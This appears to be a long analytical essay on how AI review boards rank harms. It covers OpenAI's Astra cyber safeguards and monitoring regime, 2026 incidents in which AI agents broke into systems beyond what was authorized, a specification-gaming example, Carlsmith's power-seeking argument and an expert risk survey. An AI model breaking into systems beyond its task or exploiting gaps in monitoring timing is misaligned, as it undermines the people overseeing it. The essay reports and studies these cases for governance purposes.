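OpenAI then had to guard against two dangers, criminals who might use Astra and the model itself acting without permission. It reported these results:

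| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused disallowed cyber requests designed to get around its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task | 56% | 0% |

These are large improvements, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve in the first test, so OpenAI added further filters and monitoring. OpenAI ran the second test, a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, without the usual cyber safeguards. Success there is encouraging, though a model might behave differently in a situation its trainers had not just experienced.

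OpenAI released Astra to most customers without its most advanced hacking abilities. It gave those abilities to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. The company expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from using Astra to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless described Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

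It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own framework. Under version 2, the company should halt development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. After its two-week pause, it continued smaller projects and restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it publicly confirmed Astra's level. By then it had described new safeguards in blog posts, but it does not appear to have published a new version of the framework.

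OpenAI could argue that those posts specified the safeguards and that it acted before it was certain of the level. A critic could reply that OpenAI wrote the standard while deciding whether it had met it. The framework leaves both judgements to OpenAI, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

### Rules that changed after the 2026 incidents

The Hugging Face breach was one of at least two times in 2026 that an AI agent went beyond what its developers had authorized. InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later case in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. It also reports that OpenAI had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models while it worked on safety. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but said it had decided this independently of any incidents.

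OpenAI previously concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and its largest reinforcement-learning runs. In August it began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement to any use with tools. Automated detectors check the model's internals for signs of trouble and pass what they find to more powerful systems, which examine the model's actions and recorded reasoning.

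OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. If both steps took the full time, an agent could continue for about an hour. The company estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

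OpenAI also separated risky projects more thoroughly from each other and from the internet. By November, it had concluded that it should train its frontier models with no live internet access, and was using teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. However, OpenAI says only that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the committee may not see every case.

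### What the White House accord asks for

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to set up four layers of control. The first two, both internal, are safeguards on the models and a team that checks whether those safeguards work.

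The third layer is an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company, who checks whether the controls and monitoring work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore choose an evaluator whose methods suit it, although the signatories promised to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

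The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board, which oversees the whole process, receives reports from both the internal team and the outside evaluator, and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Under OpenAI's framework, the equivalent committee can ask management for reports. A direct report from an outsider would be a useful addition, because a director might learn about a disagreement that managers would rather settle themselves.

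The safety accord that Trump signed with tech CEOs covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without permission. These risks are similar to the ones OpenAI chose. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories accepted that governments might later turn the measures into law.

OpenAI's November agreement with four outside evaluators fits the accord's third layer, whether or not the accord prompted it. By 1 December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had gone further, proposing shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom reports that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass such a limit. Hours before OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,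 had proposed legislation on the pace of development.

OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. The proposal didn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

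### Harms these committees leave to other teams

Discrimination, emotional dependence and everyday political manipulation fall outside OpenAI's tracked categories, though the company has people working on them. Its framework mentions research on bias and emotional well-being, and investigators who look for misuse of its products. It gives much less detail about what these people can do if they find a serious problem shortly before a release.

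The chief executive can delay a model for any reason, including evidence that it treats some users unfairly. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a High result on a weapons test triggers required safeguards, a report and a recommendation from the advisory group, but evidence of unfair treatment triggers none of these. Employees can report possible violations of the framework, but a biased model doesn't violate it. Researchers who wanted to delay one would have to persuade a senior manager, or find another company rule or a law that required a delay.

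A separate product review, such as Microsoft's, can provide a formal way to decide what to do about these harms. At Google DeepMind, a team worried that a model could be used for mass manipulation can also cite a threshold in the safety framework. A colleague who finds that the same model gives worse medical advice to women can't use that threshold and would have to rely on Google's broader AI principles.

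## How different criteria rank the same harms

Review bodies can agree on all the facts about worse medical advice for women and a possible weapon, yet disagree about which is more urgent, because they measure different things. Microsoft's triggers mainly concern how badly a product could hurt someone. OpenAI's category tests also cover whether the harm is new and whether it could be repaired, while Stanford's panellists had to combine everything into a single concern score.

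### Eight criteria

| Criterion | Meaning | Example question about a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely the harm is within a stated period | Will the tool treat some applicants unfairly in the next five years? |
| Severity | How badly it would hurt each person | What does a lost job offer cost somebody? |
| Number affected | How many people it would hurt | How many applicants would the tool reject unfairly? |
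| Reversibility | Whether anyone could undo it or make up for it | Could the employer find those people later and compensate them? |
| Distribution | Who would bear it | Do they already struggle to find work? |
| Added risk | How much worse things would be than without the AI system | Is the tool more biased than the managers it replaces? |
| Strength of evidence | How good the reasons are for the other estimates | Has anybody tested the tool? |
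| Scope for review | How much of the harm reviewers could prevent, and with how much work | Could they fix the bias in a week? |

Added risk is hard to judge because it depends on what people would otherwise get. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) quotes an anonymous expert on a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain patients, who then miss out on transplants and are more likely to die waiting. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance doesn't cover. A board would rank the formula as a serious harm if it counted every death linked to it, but might rank it much lower if it compared the formula with the patients' alternative.

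Strength of evidence is also separate from probability. A 50% estimate might come from a test on thousands of job applications or from one expert's judgment. Both estimates produce the same ranking now, but the expert's is much more likely to change.

### Expected harm

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, contrast two international standards. ISO 31000, a general guide for organizations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a company's objectives can include its profits. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The second definition suits an ethics board better, and the board can turn it into a calculation by including the number of people:

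expected harm = probability × people affected × severity for each person

Suppose severity runs from 0 for no harm to 1 for a death. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Harm | Probability | People | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring tool rejects applicants unfairly | 0.5 | 20,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| A chatbot weakens its users' judgement | 0.2 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 2,000 |
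| Somebody uses a model to kill on a huge scale | 0.0001 | 10,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

By expected harm, the chatbot ranks first and the other two tie. However, nobody can measure a probability of one in 10,000 for an event that has never happened. If the true probability could be ten times lower or higher, the expected harm from catastrophic misuse could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000. Catastrophic misuse would rank last at the low end of that range and first by a wide margin at the high end.

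If the board thinks the low, middle and high probabilities are equally plausible, it should average them rather than use the middle one. The average expected harm is then (100 + 1,000 + 10,000) ÷ 3 = 3,700, which puts misuse ahead of the chatbot. Most of that average comes from the high estimate, so the ranking depends heavily on how plausible the board finds it.

The severity figures matter just as much. Many people would find a severity of 0.1 far too high, because it means that ten unfair rejections count as much as one death. At 0.01, the hiring tool's expected harm falls to 100. More research could show what happens to people who lose a job offer, but the board would still have to make a moral judgement about how many of them should count as much as one death.

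### What a risk matrix leaves out

Many organizations avoid exact figures by using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and consequences along the other. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories that could be used by companies trying to build AI as capable as people at a wide range of tasks. They strongly recommend matrices because they let companies compare risks and set priorities.

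The matrix below uses the same three harms. The consequence of each is the number of people multiplied by severity, which gives 2,000 for the hiring tool, 10,000 for the chatbot and 10 million for misuse. Each axis has three levels, numbered from 1 to 3, and the score in each box is the product of its two levels.

| | Small (under 5,000) | Large (5,000 to 500,000) | Extreme (over 500,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
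| **Likely (over 25%)** | 3: hiring tool | 6 | 9 |
| **Possible (1% to 25%)** | 2 | 4: chatbot | 6 |
| **Rare (under 1%)** | 1 | 2 | 3: misuse |

The matrix initially gives the same order as before, with the chatbot first and the other two tied. If misuse becomes ten times more likely, its probability is still only 0.1%, so it stays in the same box with a score of 3. Misuse then has five times the chatbot's expected harm but still ranks below it, because the matrix doesn't show the uncertainty that determined the order.

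The choice of boundaries can also determine the ranking. If "large" started at 20,000 instead of 5,000, the chatbot would move one box to the left, score 2 and drop from first place to last, even though the harm itself would be the same. Whoever sets the boundaries therefore has some control over the priorities, perhaps without noticing.

One advantage of a risk matrix is that it uses labels such as "rare" instead of probabilities like 0.0001, which can look more precise than they are. It also lets a board see quickly which cases deserve a closer look. A matrix is most damaging when the board keeps only the scores and discards the estimates behind them.

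### What a review could prevent

So far the board has ranked harms by size, but its hours are limited and it wants to know what they would achieve. Suppose it estimates how much of each harm a review would avert, again with invented figures.

| Harm | Expected harm | Share averted | Harm averted | Hours needed | Harm averted per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 10 | 50 |
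| Chatbot | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Catastrophic misuse | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |

The hiring tool now clearly ranks first, because reviewers know how to test for bias and can ask the developer to fix it, but have few ways to stop a determined attacker. The order stays the same even if misuse is ten times more likely than estimated. A review of misuse would then avert 5 units of harm per hour, half as much as a review of the chatbot.

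A board with 100 hours could review the hiring tool and the chatbot in 30 hours and avert 700 units of harm. If it spent all 100 hours on the misuse case instead, it would avert 50 units, or 500 at the highest probability. After reviewing the first two, it could put the remaining 70 hours toward the misuse case, but only if a partial review had some value. If more hiring tools kept arriving, the board might never review the misuse case.

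The shares of harm averted are probably the weakest figures here. A committee that has never examined a weapons risk has little basis for choosing 5%. If the right figure were 50%, the misuse review would avert 5 units per hour at the middle probability and 50 at the highest, the same as the hiring tool review.

Researchers have combined importance with tractability, meaning how much progress people can make on a problem, in a similar way. *Expert Survey* (2025), which covered priorities for research on AI reliability and security, multiplied an importance score by a tractability score, up to a maximum of 25. An area that scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability gets 10, so it ranks below one that scores 3 and 4, which gets 12. The experts rated eight research areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. The ranking is useful to a funder with that budget,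 but a government with a hundred times as much might find some of those eight areas more promising.

### Worst outcomes and worst-off people

A board could also ignore probability and rank harms by their worst possible outcome. Misuse would then come first with 10 million deaths, followed by the chatbot at 10,000 units and the hiring tool at 2,000. This rule makes some sense for irreversible harms, since a board can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone involved. But it needs a minimum probability, or else anyone could get their case ranked first by imagining a large enough disaster.

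Giving priority to the worst-off changes the ranking again. Philosophers who favour it hold that a loss matters more when it falls on someone who already has less. Suppose the hiring tool mostly rejects people who have been out of work for years, and the board counts each of their losses three times. The tool's expected harm rises from 1,000 to 3,000, ahead of the chatbot at 2,000 and misuse at 1,000. Any weight above 2 would put the hiring tool first.

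"Worst-off" can also refer to people's position after the harm. Misuse then comes first, however poor the job applicants are, because the victims of a mass attack lose their lives. A board that promises to protect the most vulnerable should explain whether it means people who are vulnerable today or those who stand to lose the most.

### How 272 experts ranked 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues, a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland, tried to rank AI risks by surveying 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

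The 24 risk areas come from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They include discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy, weapons, environmental damage and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, so 163 people had the relevant expertise for lack of transparency but only 34 for environmental harm.

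For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, publishes the definitions, which cover ten kinds of harm. These are three of them:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
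| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Experts did this twice. In the "business as usual" scenario, organizations and governments continued their existing practices without any further measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they made cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were:

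| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing to release AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

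Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 stayed at 5% or more. The experts thought social and environmental harms could become catastrophic, as could weapons and AI systems that escape control.

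The order of the risks depends on the measure used to rank them. Three risks tie on average severity, but racing drops behind concentration of power when ranked by the chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, racing falls to 7%, below environmental harm at 12%. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* lets visitors switch between some of these rankings. The exact order near the top also isn't reliable, because the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval runs from about 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and from 12% to about 22% for racing.

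### How the survey's scale affects its ranking

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how the average works. Each level's number, from 1 to 5, counts in proportion to the points that experts gave it. If they put half their points on minor harm, 40% on substantial and 10% on catastrophic, the average is:

(0.5 × 2) + (0.4 × 3) + (0.1 × 5) = 2.7

Averaging the harm levels treats them as equally spaced, but the differences in deaths between levels are very unequal. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm and one with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm both average exactly 3. The first would cause at most 99 casualties, while the second has a 50% chance of killing more than a million people. A board that used only the averages would miss this difference, so the separate figures for catastrophe are more informative here.

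The catastrophic level also combines very different outcomes. It starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which treats one death as equivalent to $100,000. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, so a risk with one catastrophic harm could get the same rating as a risk with several.

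MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most established risk management frameworks, and so calls for substantial mitigations. That is hard to dispute if the expert estimating the risk had a million deaths in mind, but less obvious if the expert meant $100 billion in fraud losses spread around the world. The published percentages don't distinguish between the two.

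A harm can also rank low when the scale has no column for it. Overreliance on AI came eighth out of 24 when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th by severity. This risk includes emotional dependence on chatbots, which threatens personal autonomy, but none of the ten columns directly measures damage to a person's judgement. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing concerns the scale didn't fully capture, or that some risks outside their own fields came to mind more easily. Either way, a board that used this scale would probably rank the chatbot in the invented example very low.

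The experts also agreed little on their top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, though only 26.8% of the experts included them in their top three. Concentration of power followed with 23.5%, then disinformation with 22.1%.

### What an expert ranking can settle

In a Delphi survey, an expert who has misread a definition can discover this from the other participants' comments and change the rating. Any disagreement that remains is therefore more likely to be real. In this survey, the experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. A board can also learn from such a survey that informed people worry about a risk missing from its own list.

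The percentages are harder to treat as forecasts. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate predictions, and they note that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about its dangers, and the experts rated risks they had chosen to study. Saeri and colleagues consider the results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, but only to within a factor of ten. In the invented example, an error of that size moved catastrophic misuse from first place to last.

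No survey of experts can settle how much moral weight each harm deserves. Expertise in computer security doesn't qualify anyone to decide how many lost jobs are as bad as a death, or whether harm to poor people should count for more. Saeri and colleagues asked experts who was most vulnerable, and the experts chose AI users and members of the public affected by AI. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments. But the survey's severity scores don't give extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off.

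Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask how easy each risk would be to reduce, as they acknowledge. The drop in ratings from one scenario to the other is a hint, but experts may have imagined quite different measures, and risks with higher ratings could drop further. A board that wants to rank cases by harm averted per hour would have to estimate for itself how easy each risk is to reduce.

Finally, the experts judged whole categories of risk across the world, while a board has to judge a particular project. The category "weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a government's autonomous weapons programme and a lone attacker with an ordinary chatbot. A hiring tool that screens 200 applicants a year needs a different review from one that screens two million, though both belong under "discrimination".

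## The arguments for putting present or catastrophic harms first

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known critique of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote that paper, promptly objected. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The two sides disagreed about which harms deserved attention, and a review body faces the same question when it sets its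 agenda.

### The case for present harms

*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, describes the harms of AI as "real and present" and attributes them to what people and corporations do with automated systems. Gebru and her three co-authors wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

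Putting present harms first has practical advantages for a review body. The victims exist, so reviewers can ask them what went wrong. Reviewers can also test a remedy, as Microsoft did with its image generator's filters. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that investigates automated systems, tested chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the group, reports that the safeguards did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates. A company that learns this can fix the safeguards before the next election.

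Another argument concerns justice. Present harms often fall on people with little power, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses the phrase "deferred justice" for critics' fear that fair treatment will have to wait until somebody has dealt with speculative future risks. That wait could be very long, since nobody can say when those risks will be over. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

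Müller and Spielkamp also argue that no amount of benefit elsewhere can outweigh a violation of somebody's basic rights, so an expected-harm calculation leaves out something essential. If police detain an innocent woman because of a faulty face match, they have wronged her, regardless of the total harms and benefits. This is a good reason to refuse a project, but it helps less with triage, because a mass attack would violate people's rights too, and a board that takes all rights seriously still has to decide which case to examine first.

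The last argument concerns motives. Müller and Spielkamp argue that talk of superintelligence suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their profits. They reason that business continues if the technology remains controllable, and that profits no longer matter if it doesn't. In their view, such talk also makes companies look responsible while they avoid questions about the harm their products do now. Mitchell likewise told Reuters that the 2023 letter promoted a set of priorities that benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors included the Musk Foundation.

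A company's motives don't show whether a danger is real, but they are a reason to check its claims. The argument from motives was stronger before 2026. OpenAI has since paused training, held back a model and accepted costly monitoring, so concern about catastrophic risk does sometimes interfere with business. But a company that chooses its own safeguards can still choose ones it can afford and neglect the harms they don't address.

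Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch object to making artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with broad human-level abilities, the sole focus, but they do not reject long-term risks. They say that future people matter, that powerful models already need governing, and that they are willing to borrow forecasting methods from other fields. A board that agreed with them could still keep a biosecurity expert.

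### The case for catastrophic risks

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kasirzadeh (2024) recalls in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google, told CNN that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". The remark was dismissive, but the point about scale is serious. A review body does something valuable if it prevents a thousand unfair rejections, or if it makes an engineered pandemic slightly less likely, because a pandemic could kill millions of people.

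The argument for putting catastrophic harms first is stronger if those harms are irreversible. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says that people get no second chance with existential risks, whereas they can recover from mistakes in ordinary cybersecurity. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares his reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people will manage such dangers by developing AI gradually. LeCun expects each new attack to lead to a new defence, much as spam led to spam filters. A board that accepts LeCun's view can wait for the first failures and learn from them, but that would be too late if Yampolskiy is right.

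This is why people who put catastrophe first want to act on incomplete evidence. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Müller and Spielkamp quote and dispute, write that "some solutions need to be started well in advance." For an engineered pandemic, evidence as direct as we have for discrimination would have to include victims, and by then it would be far too late to act. Test results, however, are an intermediate kind of evidence. OpenAI restricted Astra because of its results in hacking tests, without waiting for a criminal to use it.

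A review body's priorities may also depend on who else could act. Journalists, courts and regulators can investigate a biased product after it goes on sale, but only a developer can test an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. The developer's safety committee therefore has a special reason to look for catastrophic risks, even if society as a whole should spend more effort on present harms. By the same reasoning, a hospital's ethics board has very little reason to study bioweapons. A weakness of this argument is that outsiders may not catch what a company's reviewers miss, since rejected job applicants, for example, often don't know that software rejected them.

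A board can put catastrophic harms first without caring about people who will live thousands of years from now, because a pandemic that kills ten million living people would be reason enough to worry. Some advocates do appeal to future generations. But in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) say it is an oversimplification to treat all AI safety researchers as committed to strong longtermism, which is roughly the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions.

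### Can such uncertain probabilities guide a board?

The AI researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) interpret this as doubt that anyone can work productively on the problem yet. The comparison is much weaker now for hacking, because the dangerous models exist, but it still has some force for superintelligence.

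Müller and Spielkamp object more generally to what they call false precision, where arithmetic makes a guess look like a measurement. We know how often a coin lands heads because we can toss it many times, but for AGI, researchers can only collect experts' personal judgements about something that has never happened. If someone then multiplies a 1% chance of extinction by a practically unlimited number of future lives, the result will exceed any present concern.

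One reply is that a board can't avoid such judgements. If it spends no time on a risk because nobody can measure it, it has in effect treated the probability as close to zero, which is also a guess. Boards already rely on personal judgement when they ask one experienced colleague whether a new hiring tool is likely to be biased. Müller and Spielkamp also rely on it when they describe a path to collapse that starts with human rights violations, weakens democracy and leaves countries unable to cooperate against serious threats. They call this path about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They may be right about the path, but nobody has measured its probability either. They also acknowledge that their claim about bias in longtermist methods needs more empirical research.

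The false precision objection succeeds against a ranking that depends on counting unlimited future lives, because then even a risk with an absurdly small probability ranks first and no evidence could realistically change the order. The objection is much weaker against a board that counts only people alive today, considers a range of probabilities and reserves some hours for serious but poorly understood risks. The board can reserve those hours without an exact ranking, as long as it believes the danger is more than a remote possibility and has some idea of what its reviewers could do about it.

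### Why loss of control and personal autonomy need separate arguments

The best-known argument for catastrophic loss of control has six steps. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes them from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who considers what might happen by 2070:

1. People become able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
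3. It is much harder to build agents whose goals suit us than ones that merely seem good enough to use.
4. Some of the badly aligned agents seek power over people.
5. This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith assesses each step assuming the earlier ones are true, so the probabilities multiply. A board member who gives each of the six steps a 50% chance gets 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, while one who gives each step 20% gets 0.2⁶, or about one in 16,000. Their estimates are more than 200 times apart, even though they disagree fairly modestly at each step.

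Thorstad concentrates on steps three and four. Defenders often argue that power would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so most agents will seek it. He replies that money would help him achieve many of his goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if agents want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He accepts that AI systems sometimes learn the wrong goal. One system meant to keep tomatoes watered scored well by putting a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see the dry ones. But he thinks such failures fall far short of world domination.

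Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up its research if it were superintelligent and had to cure cancer as fast as possible. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weaker evidence than his bank example, because it shows what a model writes when asked about ethics, and an agent may behave differently during a long task. The models that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why breaking into a company is wrong. But that breach fell far short of an attempt to disempower humanity, so it doesn't refute Thorstad.

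A board can require safeguards without deciding whether all six steps of Carlsmith's argument are correct. If an agent enters a hospital's computer network without permission, for example, people have lost control of it in a way that could hurt patients.

The case for protecting personal autonomy uses none of these steps. Suppose a companion chatbot has no access to other software and does exactly what its maker intends, which is to persuade lonely customers to keep paying. The company has not lost control of the chatbot, and better control might make the manipulation more effective. The board needs to know whether customers understand what is happening and can leave. With an agent that maintains servers and never talks to the public, the board might worry about what the agent could do with its access but have no reason to worry about anyone's emotional dependence.

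People also argue differently about present and catastrophic harms. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break arguments from Lex Fridman's interview podcast into their premises, such as facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Guests who disagreed about existential risk mostly differed in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. Yampolskiy and LeCun, for example, agree about the current state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. Values and definitions mattered more in disagreements about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, cited measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the measurements, but he questioned whether feeling better with an artificial partner was the kind of good they were meant to capture, which another loneliness trial wouldn't resolve.

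The researchers compared arguments from one podcast, whose guests tend to be scientists and technologists, and their software had to fill in premises that speakers left unstated. They compared optimists with pessimists on the same topic, but two people might agree on the probability of a catastrophe and still disagree about whether a board should deal with discrimination first. The study therefore can't show that the whole dispute over priorities is about forecasts.

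### Four ways of refusing the choice, tried on one case

Several researchers think boards shouldn't have to choose between present and catastrophic harms. To see how far their proposals help, suppose a government wants an AI agent to run its housing benefit. The agent would read claims, decide how much each person gets and send instructions to the payment system. An ethics board has 60 hours to review it. Half the members want to find out whether the agent wrongly refuses disabled people or people with foreign names. The others are more worried about giving it access to a national payment system.

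Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) would tell both halves to take an interest in each other's work. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, they argue that policies and collaborations developed now could affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on immediate problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans. If this board insists that an official can overrule the agent, other departments may copy the rule when they buy more powerful systems. Someone used to planning for disasters might ask what will happen in ten years, when the officials who know how to assess a claim have retired, a useful question that the members who care about wrongful refusals might not have thought of. Sharing ideas in this way doesn't settle how to divide the 60 hours, because both halves still want most of them.

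Prunkl and Whittlestone think "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four different things, and that each is a matter of degree. For the benefits agent, they come out like this:

| Dimension | What it asks | The benefits agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Does the harm come from current AI or something much more advanced? | Mostly current AI |
| Impacts | When would people feel the effects? | Wrong refusals within weeks, but a weaker right to appeal could last for decades |
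| Certainty | How well do we understand the harm? | Reviewers can test for wrong refusals, but can only guess at lasting effects on appeals |
| Extremity | How large could it be? | From one eviction to a failure of payments across the country |

The table shows a long-lasting harm from technology that already exists, which the two labels would hide. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who mostly study this kind of problem, say researchers have neglected it. The labels can also make people argue past each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it coming soon. Separating the dimensions lets the board tell whether its members disagree about the agent's abilities or about how much speculation to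 accept, but the board still has to decide how much each dimension matters.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, are more interested in reaching a decision. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where people who can't agree on principles still agree on what to do. They recommend it when the disagreement is hard to resolve and the practical problem is urgent, and they cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one success. Every member of the benefits board might support a complete log of the agent's actions, a human decision before it stops anyone's payments, and a trial in one city, even if their reasons differ. Some would want the log to find out whom the agent refuses, and others to check whether it does anything it wasn't told to do.

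This approach helps the board most, because it produces conditions that a government could put in a contract. But once the shared conditions are in place, it can't tell the members whether to spend the remaining 20 hours testing for bias or trying to break into the payment system. They need other reasons for preferring one. Stix and Maas also argue that experts influence policy more when they cooperate. They contrast a damaging public quarrel over nanotechnology in 2003 with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on standards for work with recombinant DNA. These examples are suggestive, but Stix and Maas give only three historical cases, which can't show that cooperation made the difference.

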